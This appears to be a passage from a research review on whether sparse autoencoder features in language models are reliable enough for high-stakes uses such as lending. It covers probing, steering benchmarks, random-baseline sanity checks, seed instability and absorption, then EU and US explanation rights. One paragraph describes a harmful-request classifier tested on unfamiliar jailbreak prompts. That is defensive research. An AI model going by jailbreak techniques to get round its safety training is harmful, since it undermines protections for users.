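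On eight tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, the researchers changed the language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression usually performed better than probes on the latents, but the latents' labels helped show what had gone wrong. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent labelled as objects and materials from scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the probe's eight latents by relevance and kept only the top one, the AUC rose by 0.024. The same method raised it by 0.052 on another task, though a third task seemed to need all eight latents.

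Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar "jailbreaks" (additions meant to get round a model's safety training) and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

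A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder latent matched it. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but slightly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected these probes to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a probe with few concepts would ignore accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

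Some of the loss came from reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the raw activations on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

The comparison was slightly biased against the latents, because the team had already used them to improve the data for every method. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to represent question marks. The harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could do well by detecting punctuation. The team removed differences of this kind before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. The team doubts that it would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone.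 But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults with an ordinary probe, by reading the texts it scored highest.

### Why DeepMind cut back its work on autoencoders

The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. It wrote that the probing result alone would not have been enough, but other groups had also reported failures in steering models and in removing dangerous knowledge from them. Autoencoders had known flaws, such as absorption and missing concepts, and their successes mostly came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches). The team reasoned that if the method were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where it beats simple alternatives. It still recommended autoencoders for investigating puzzling behaviour, and it did not ask other researchers to stop working on them.

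Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear latent for every concept, might not produce probes that cope better with unfamiliar data. That depends on whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, which is a separate question from how good the autoencoder is. He also argued that if a method that involves no interpretation performs better, people should become less confident in interpretability as a whole, not only in autoencoders.

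He proposed a fairer test, in which people read the latents' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. His example is a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A researcher can switch off the latents that represent gender, even without data in which gender and occupation vary separately. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since turned out to work well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

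Members of the DeepMind team accepted part of this. They had written in the report that they were no longer sure a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe. But one replied that slightly worse results than the probe's would have been acceptable, whereas a clear gap suggests that the autoencoder didn't find the right concept. Another commenter doubted that people would often face Marks's situation, where nobody can get data that isolates the unwanted concept. The commenter argued that they could collect such data with the effort they would otherwise put into interpretability.

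Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether the latents are accurate. But it does show that a harmful-request classifier built from a few readable latents performs somewhat worse on unfamiliar prompts than one without that restriction.

### Steering a model towards a concept

Researchers can also change what a model writes by adding a latent's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at every token. Anthropic used the Golden Gate Bridge latent to produce a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge. If this worked reliably, engineers could adjust a model using latents whose meaning they understand.

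*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of steering with other ways of getting the same result. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. The concepts came from published labels of the autoencoders' own latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. A language model generated 144 short training texts per concept. The benchmark then tested how well the methods could detect the concept in new texts, and how well they could make the Gemma model write about it while following an unrelated instruction.

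Another language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A grade of 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0, so a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the concept earns nothing. These are the averages over the four layers:

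| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
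| Counting words | 0.914 | |

"Difference in means" takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the sparse autoencoder latents at both tasks, even though it takes almost no computation once the texts exist and generating 144 of them cost less than one cent.

The two SAE rows show that bad labels caused most of the SAE's shortfall in detection. When the researchers chose the latent by its label, the AUC was 0.695. When they used the training texts to find the best latent, it was 0.917, so a single readable latent came within 0.023 of the linear probe. However, counting words did about as well, so the texts' vocabulary was probably enough to identify the concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that better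 labels might improve the autoencoders' results.

Using the training texts to choose the latent did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, so a direction that works for detecting a concept does not necessarily work for steering the model toward it. Prompting had an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

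### Whether more readable autoencoders steer better

The autoencoders in *AxBench* may not have been readable enough. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored readability by how well a latent's label predicts which new texts activate the latent, and they scored steering the same way Wu and colleagues did.

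Kendall's rank correlation between the autoencoders' readability and steering scores was 0.298. This is the share of autoencoder pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. So if we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the more readable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token. It was slightly negative among those with about 500 or more, though the samples were too small to rule out chance.

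Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Keeping only the latents with a large effect raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the larger one. Both scores are still far below the score of about 1.07 for prompting on the larger model in *AxBench*, although the two studies tested different concepts.

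The paper's abstract reports that after this selection the correlation between readability and usefulness vanishes. The correlation behind this claim, −0.069, is between readability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the steering score afterwards. Suppose selection raises a readable autoencoder's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and an unreadable one's from 0.1 to 0.2. Both improve by 100%, so readability is unrelated to the improvement, but the readable one still scores twice as high. The result therefore shows that readability doesn't predict how much an autoencoder gains from selection, but leaves open whether readable latents are still somewhat better for steering once the weak ones are gone.

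In a later study, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found more encouraging scores by improving the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that appears on the posts where the latent is often active and not on the others. They removed rare tags and latents with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches per forum. Finally, they steered the larger Gemma model with each latent and checked whether it wrote about the tag's topic.

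On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but prompting was still better. The LoRA score came from the original experiment, which used more awkward concepts. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to simple tags, and LoRA might have too if they had rerun it. They also chose the concepts by looking for good latents, so their experiment doesn't show whether the autoencoder has a good latent for the concept an engineer needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. Steering is valuable as a check on labels, because a label that predicts what a latent makes the model write is unlikely to be an accident of the texts used to find it.

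### A tabular predictor built from latents

The evidence so far concerns language models, but a lender or hospital often works with tables. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, built a sparse autoencoder into a neural network for tabular data, so that the network's predictions depend only on the latents. They trained it in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network to predict the outcome.
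2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. Retrain the network's output layer so that it works from the autoencoder's reconstruction.
4. Combine the decoder and the output layer. Both only multiply and add, so together they amount to one set of weights from the latents to the answer.

The prediction is then a weighted sum of latents, like a scoring table. To interpret each latent, a separate program takes the training cases that activate it most strongly and searches for a short rule that describes them, such as "aged 20 or under and works at most 24 hours a week".

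Elhadri and colleagues scored the models by macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the possible answers, so rare answers count as much as common ones. The last column below gives the better result from logistic regression or a decision tree on each data set.

| Data set | XNNTab | Ordinary network | XGBoost | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
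| Credit risk | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.921 |
| Forest type | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 |
| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 |
| Cars | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

Adding the autoencoder caused essentially no loss in the network's performance. This is the strongest result in favour of latents so far, and it differs sharply from the result when researchers ran GPT-4 on a reconstruction. The retraining in step 3 is a likely reason for the difference. The only layer after the autoencoder was retrained on the reconstruction, whereas GPT-4's later layers had not been trained on one.

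XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, still predicted better on six of the seven data sets. The difference was negligible for gestures but large for forest types. On the credit-risk data set, which has only 1,000 cases, plain logistic regression matched XNNTab and would be much easier to read. The comparison leaves out explainable boosting machines, which usually come closer to the accuracy of boosted trees than simple linear models do, so it can't show that XNNTab is the best readable choice for tabular data.

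It is also harder to read than the paper's claim of full interpretability suggests. A loan officer would have to look at 19 active latents for an average credit decision, and the forest model uses about 115 at a time. The rules are short, with two or three conditions each, but they only partly describe the latents. In the income data, the rule for one latent is "female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24 hours a week". It covers 24% of the training cases that strongly activate that latent and doesn't explain the other 76%. The model also uses some latents for which the program finds no rule.

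Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete. The weights are exact, like those of a scoring table, but the rules only approximately describe what the weights apply to. XNNTab therefore keeps the accuracy of the underlying network but loses some fidelity in its explanations.

### Matching statements written in different notations

Mathematicians use several computer languages to write proofs that software can check, and the same theorem can look very different in each. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to find a statement's counterpart in another language. The method runs the statement and each candidate through a language model, converts the activations into latents with an autoencoder, and selects the candidate whose latents are most similar to the statement's.

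Their method gives more weight to rare latents. If N is the number of statements and a latent is active on n of them, its weight is

ln(N / (1 + n)),

or zero if this is negative. Among 1,000 statements, a latent that is active on nine of them has a weight of 4.6, and one that is active on all of them has a weight of zero. Search engines have long treated words in the same way, since "the" says little about what a page is about.

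The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct answer in the program's list. First place counts 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. These are the results with Gemma-2-9B:

| Task | Matching words | Raw activations | Latents, unweighted | Latents, weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
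| Lean to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

The gains over raw activations are large for Metamath and HOL Light, whose notations look very different from Lean's. Ordinary programs show almost no gain. Programmers tend to keep the same names when they rewrite a program in another language, so matching words already works about as well as any other method. The method also beat raw activations at matching database columns and medical terms, usually by around 0.1.

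The gain of 0.45 on Metamath looks more impressive than it is because the raw activations did unusually badly with Gemma. With Llama-3.1-8B, the raw activations scored 0.646 and the weighted latents 0.787. Even with Gemma, the latents beat simple word matching on Metamath by only 0.046.

The unweighted latents did worse than raw activations on most tasks because a few very common latents dominated the comparison. One, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", was among the five largest contributions to 99% of the matches that the researchers examined. Weighting latents by rarity removed it. When Yang and colleagues applied the same weighting to random directions instead of the autoencoder's, the results were worse than with raw activations on every task, so the weighting alone isn't enough. The gain comes from having separate concepts whose weights a person or a formula can adjust.

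A user can also see why the program matched two terms. It matched the Chinese term for a fee with "fee for conference" mainly because of a latent for fees and payment structures, which accounted for 88% of the similarity. A user can trace mistakes just as easily, such as the program matching "has first name" with "has name" because both activated a latent for variable names in code.

Models trained specifically for search are still better at the mathematics. One of similar size, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the formal statements, although Yang and colleagues suspect it had seen these public problems in training. Their method outperformed Qwen3-Embedding-8B on several other tasks, including medical terms, and does not need matching pairs of statements for training.

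### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that the mixed results depend on whether the user already knows which concept to look for. In the failed tests, the user named a concept and then wanted to detect it or steer towards it, which many other methods can do. In the successes, the user had to discover the concept. A linear probe can identify headlines that mention protests, for example, but only after someone has thought to look for protests.

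For example, an editor might want to know what makes readers click on a headline. A researcher could compute the latents for thousands of headlines, find the few that best predict clicks, and label them. Peng and colleagues list concepts that an autoencoder found in headlines, including protest, economic inequality and questions about how to do something. The researcher can then test a suggested concept without the autoencoder, by having people mark which new headlines mention inequality and counting the clicks. If a latent has a misleading label, this test will expose it. Low fidelity does less harm here than in a classifier people rely on every day, because it mostly wastes time on bad suggestions.

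The argument explains why autoencoders could be useful for discovery, but it doesn't show that they are better at it than other methods. Some of the evidence comes from the same researchers, since Movva also led the work on headlines. In other studies, simpler methods have matched autoencoders on discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in data sets with ordinary probes. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders in an exercise where teams had to find what was wrong with a model. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that autoencoders can suggest hypotheses, but thought it unclear whether they do this better than methods that need no compute-intensive training beforehand.

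Later results also make the distinction that Peng and colleagues drew less clear, which they partly expected, having noted that results on known concepts were improving. Jørgensen and Hansen used latents to steer a model towards named topics and scored about as well as LoRA had earlier, but they first searched for topics that the autoencoder represented well. Wang and colleagues raised their scores by discarding latents that had little effect. In both cases, the autoencoder did better when researchers could select concepts partly by how well it handled them, which a user who needs one particular concept can't do.

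The matching study fits neither group, because nobody chooses a concept beforehand, yet each task has a right answer, and the latents are better than raw activations at finding it. As in the headline example, the user has no labelled examples of the relevant concepts. Whether such examples exist may be a better way to divide the tasks than whether the concept is known, and this is close to Marks's argument about data that nobody can collect. A lender who wants to detect complaints can label a few hundred messages and train an ordinary probe, which will probably do at least as well as the latents. If the lender doesn't know what its unhappy customers have in common, it has nothing to label yet, but it can use the latents to decide where to look.

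## Whether extracted features are real parts of the model's computation

A lender that uses latents only to suggest what its unhappy customers have in common can check each suggestion without the autoencoder. It has no such check when it uses a latent to explain the model itself. If the lender says its model refused an applicant because of a latent labelled "missed payments", that explanation is correct only if the model used information about missed payments. Otherwise the explanation is readable but unfaithful, as LIME and SHAP explanations can be.

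Training sparse autoencoders doesn't guarantee that the model uses the features they extract. Training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations from a few latents, whether or not later layers use what those latents represent. Activations can also contain information about the text that the model never uses, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct that too.

### Autoencoders tested on data with known features

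Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they knew. They picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a feature. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features. They then trained four autoencoder designs on the activations, giving each the correct total number of latents and the correct number of active latents.

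Korznikov and colleagues judged the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs (JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK) explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents instead of the number for each token, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. The researchers think TopK did better because its strict per-token limit allows fewer other ways to rebuild the same activations.

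In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common. A design can miss most features and still get this reconstruction score because the score depends mostly on common features. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity.

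The share of features that an autoencoder finds also depends on how researchers build the artificial data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on data in which some features appear only together with a more general one. Chanin then paired each latent with a true feature and found average similarities between 0.56 and 0.79, far from perfect but much better than finding almost nothing. We don't know which result is closer to what happens in a real language model.

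### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with three deliberately handicapped versions:

- In the first, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the second, the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent.
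- In the third, the directions can change, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had found real features, the fully trained version should have won easily. The first row of the table gives results for JumpReLU, and the other rows give results for BatchTopK. A blank means the paper's main text gives no average for that comparison.

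| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | | |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test changes one fact and checks whether related facts stay the same. For example, after a successful edit, the model outputs Japan as Paris's country but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

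The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders rests mostly on the third version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still bring these latents much closer to a feature than chance would. The two stricter versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so full training does help with both.

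The concept-detection result is more damaging. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often correlate with a concept by chance, even if its direction is random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia language models (up to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations. Such a model can't predict text, so its latents can't be part of any useful calculation. Yet in many cases, especially with the larger models, the latents' labels were about as accurate as those for the trained model. An accurate label therefore shows that a latent responds to a recognisable pattern, but that pattern may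 come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

The trained and random models did differ on one measurement, the variety of tokens each latent responded to. This variety increased in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect of abstract concepts, while most latents in the random models still responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the automatic labelling method partly explained it.

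### Latents that change from one training run to the next

An autoencoder starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, two runs with different seeds should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents from two training runs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. By this standard, two autoencoders for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

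Many of the unshared latents were readable. One run produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. So a single run can leave out readable latents that appear in another. Overlap between runs was lower for larger autoencoders and increased with longer training. The older design with an L1 penalty was more consistent across runs than TopK, even at similar sparsity.

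Other studies report higher figures, partly because they measure different things. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a consistency score of 0.80 with TopK autoencoders and suitable design choices. That score is the average similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that were the same.

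Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the inconsistent latents matter less to GPT-2's predictions. Most latents were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. The researchers removed latents of each kind from the reconstruction and ran GPT-2 on what was left. Removing unstable latents harmed the predictions much less, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for how rarely they activate. Labels for unstable latents also tended to describe spelling, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

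The unstable latents were not simply noise, because the latents from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space. Suppose one run finds three perpendicular latents, a, b and c, and another finds

(2a + 2b − c)/3, (2a − b + 2c)/3 and (−a + 2b + 2c)/3.

These are also perpendicular and cover the same three-dimensional space. But no latent from one run has a similarity above 0.67 to any latent from the other, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would find no overlap.

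### What more training data changes

More data might be expected to make the runs agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Using the same strict definition as Paulo and Belrose, they found these overlaps for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
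|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data made the latents more reproducible, but at 50 million tokens more than half still had no close match. By contrast, with 25 million tokens reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, and a single latent detected a concept about as well with 5 million tokens as with 500 million. Two autoencoders can therefore score almost equally on these tests while dividing the activations into different latents.

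The overlap might be even lower with different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the latents have the same number in both autoencoders, which suggests that the two runs started from the same weights. They also prove that more data leads to the same latents only under certain conditions. One condition is that a single best set of latents exists, and the GPT-2 results give reason to doubt that.

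### Splitting and absorption

A latent can reappear in every run and still not match its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* with a simple task, naming the first letter of a word, because anyone can check the answer.

One of Google's autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It activated on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information that the word starts with S.

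To confirm this, the researchers switched off the "short" latent and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right letter. This had a far larger effect than switching off any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent before switching it off, there was no longer a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information carried by the latent labelled "short".

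This is absorption, as in the earlier example of Korean addresses, and training favours it because it lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with a strength of 1. Representing them with two latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is still perfect. In a simulation with four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. More data didn't reliably reduce it in experiments by Ghosh and colleagues.

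Splitting is less harmful. In another autoencoder, the researchers found one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Anyone looking for "starts with L" can find both and combine them. Researchers detect splits by adding latents to a probe one at a time and checking whether its F1 score jumps. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents an autoencoder design for concepts with subtypes, uses a rise of more than 0.03 as the threshold.

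Absorption is harder to notice because the main latent looks right on nearly every example. It is a particular problem for showing that a model does *not* use some information. If a latent for an applicant's nationality is inactive, the model may not be using nationality, or a latent for a particular surname may have absorbed the nationality feature.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Many claims about autoencoders depend on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures by repeating them on the same autoencoder, tracking their scores during training, and checking some on artificial data with known features.

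Two measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed badly. SCR automates the kind of test that Marks proposed with occupation and gender. It measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when a program switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept. TPP switches off the latents for one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. On the artificial data, SCR at its standard setting ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

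The most reliable measure is how well probes perform on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. When Chanin repeated the test on one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, the scores barely changed. But even with this measure, similar autoencoders were hard to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came first in each repetition.

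Given these results, a claim that a new design is better has little support if it depends on SCR, TPP or a small difference from a single run. A good SCR score is also not convincing evidence that autoencoders pass Marks's test.

Some unfavourable conclusions become weaker too. Korznikov and colleagues report concept-detection scores of 0.69 and 0.72 in their random-baseline tests. Chanin estimates that two single runs of this test must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable, so the test may be too noisy to show a real advantage from full training. Their editing result, 0.73 against 0.72, is harder to dismiss as noise because repeated runs of that test differ by much less. Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that latents rarely improve on ordinary probes also holds up well, since it comes from the most reliable set of tasks. The audit did not cover the measure of absorption.

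### What happens when researchers change a latent

Defenders of autoencoders can point to experiments in which changing a latent has the effect its label predicts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge chatbot and Jørgensen and Hansen's steering of Gemma. A randomly initialised model could not pass such a test, even if the labels for its latents looked good, because it can't produce coherent text.

Steering is still limited evidence about how the model normally computes. It often pushes an activation well beyond its usual strength, so it shows that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it relies on that direction without intervention. Switching a latent off during an ordinary task is a better test. The experiment on "short" is a good example because the researchers also identified which component of the latent was responsible. Changing many latents at once is less informative, since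 even autoencoders with random directions scored about 0.6 on the editing test.

Another defence is that the low overlap between runs isn't a failure, because there may be no single correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's latents as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Several divisions could be equally accurate, just as a, b and c describe the same space as the three combinations of them.

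This argument supports the autoencoder more strongly than it supports an explanation based on one latent. If two equally good autoencoders produce different reasons for the same loan refusal, the reason the lender gives depends partly on the random seed used in training. A reason that appears in both would be safer for the lender to use.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a way to find such reasons. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variation as an ordinary one. So consistency doesn't have to make the reconstruction worse, but it does require the computing power to train several autoencoders. A consistent latent could still stand for a pattern in the text that the model ignores, or have exceptions like "short", so engineers would also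 need to switch it off and look for cases it misses.

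## What high-stakes decisions require and how far feature extraction meets it

How reliable an extracted feature has to be depends on who will use it and for what, and an explanation that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. When a lender, hospital or court uses a model, an explanation may have to give the affected person a reason for the decision, help staff catch a mistake in a single case, help an auditor find a fault that affects many cases, or help a manager or regulator decide whether to approve the model.

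### Reasons for the person affected

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how the firm had assessed her, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-203/22). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions like this one. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

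The word "actually" makes an explanation's fidelity to the model a legal matter. If a lender explains a refusal with a simplified imitation of its model, and the model reached the refusal differently, the lender has probably not described what it applied. The court also held that handing over an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed step-by-step description of the process can fail for the same reason. The court suggested that a firm could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see.

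The EU's AI Act adds a second right for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that people make using the system's output, as well as fully automated ones. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it.

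The EU postponed many of the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, but probably not the one in Article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 should therefore have applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows as unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a lender might argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply in December 2027.

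American lenders have a more specific duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons, and it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, confirmed that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use black-box models, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample form unless those were the real reasons. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which both circulars interpreted, so withdrawing one circular did not remove it.

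To see what these rules ask of an explanation, suppose a lender uses this scoring table and refuses anyone with six points or more:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Debt payments take more than 40% of income | 4 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | 3 |
| Less than a year in current job | 2 |

An applicant to whom all three facts apply has nine points. The lender can give her these facts as reasons, in order of importance, and each will accurately describe how the model scored her. It can also tell her that she would get the loan if she reduced her debt payments to below 40% of her income, which would leave her with five points, or if she waited until the missed payment and the new job were both more than a year old, which would leave her with four.

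Now suppose the lender uses a network that adds up weighted latents, like the one Elhadri and colleagues built for tabular data. Their credit model had 19 active latents in an average decision. An invented list for the same applicant might look like this:

| Latent | Rule that describes it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | High debts and rents a home | +0.9 |
| 341 | No rule found | +0.7 |
| 87 | Under 25 and less than a year in current job | +0.5 |
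| 19 | Has savings | −0.3 |
| 15 others | Various | +0.3 |

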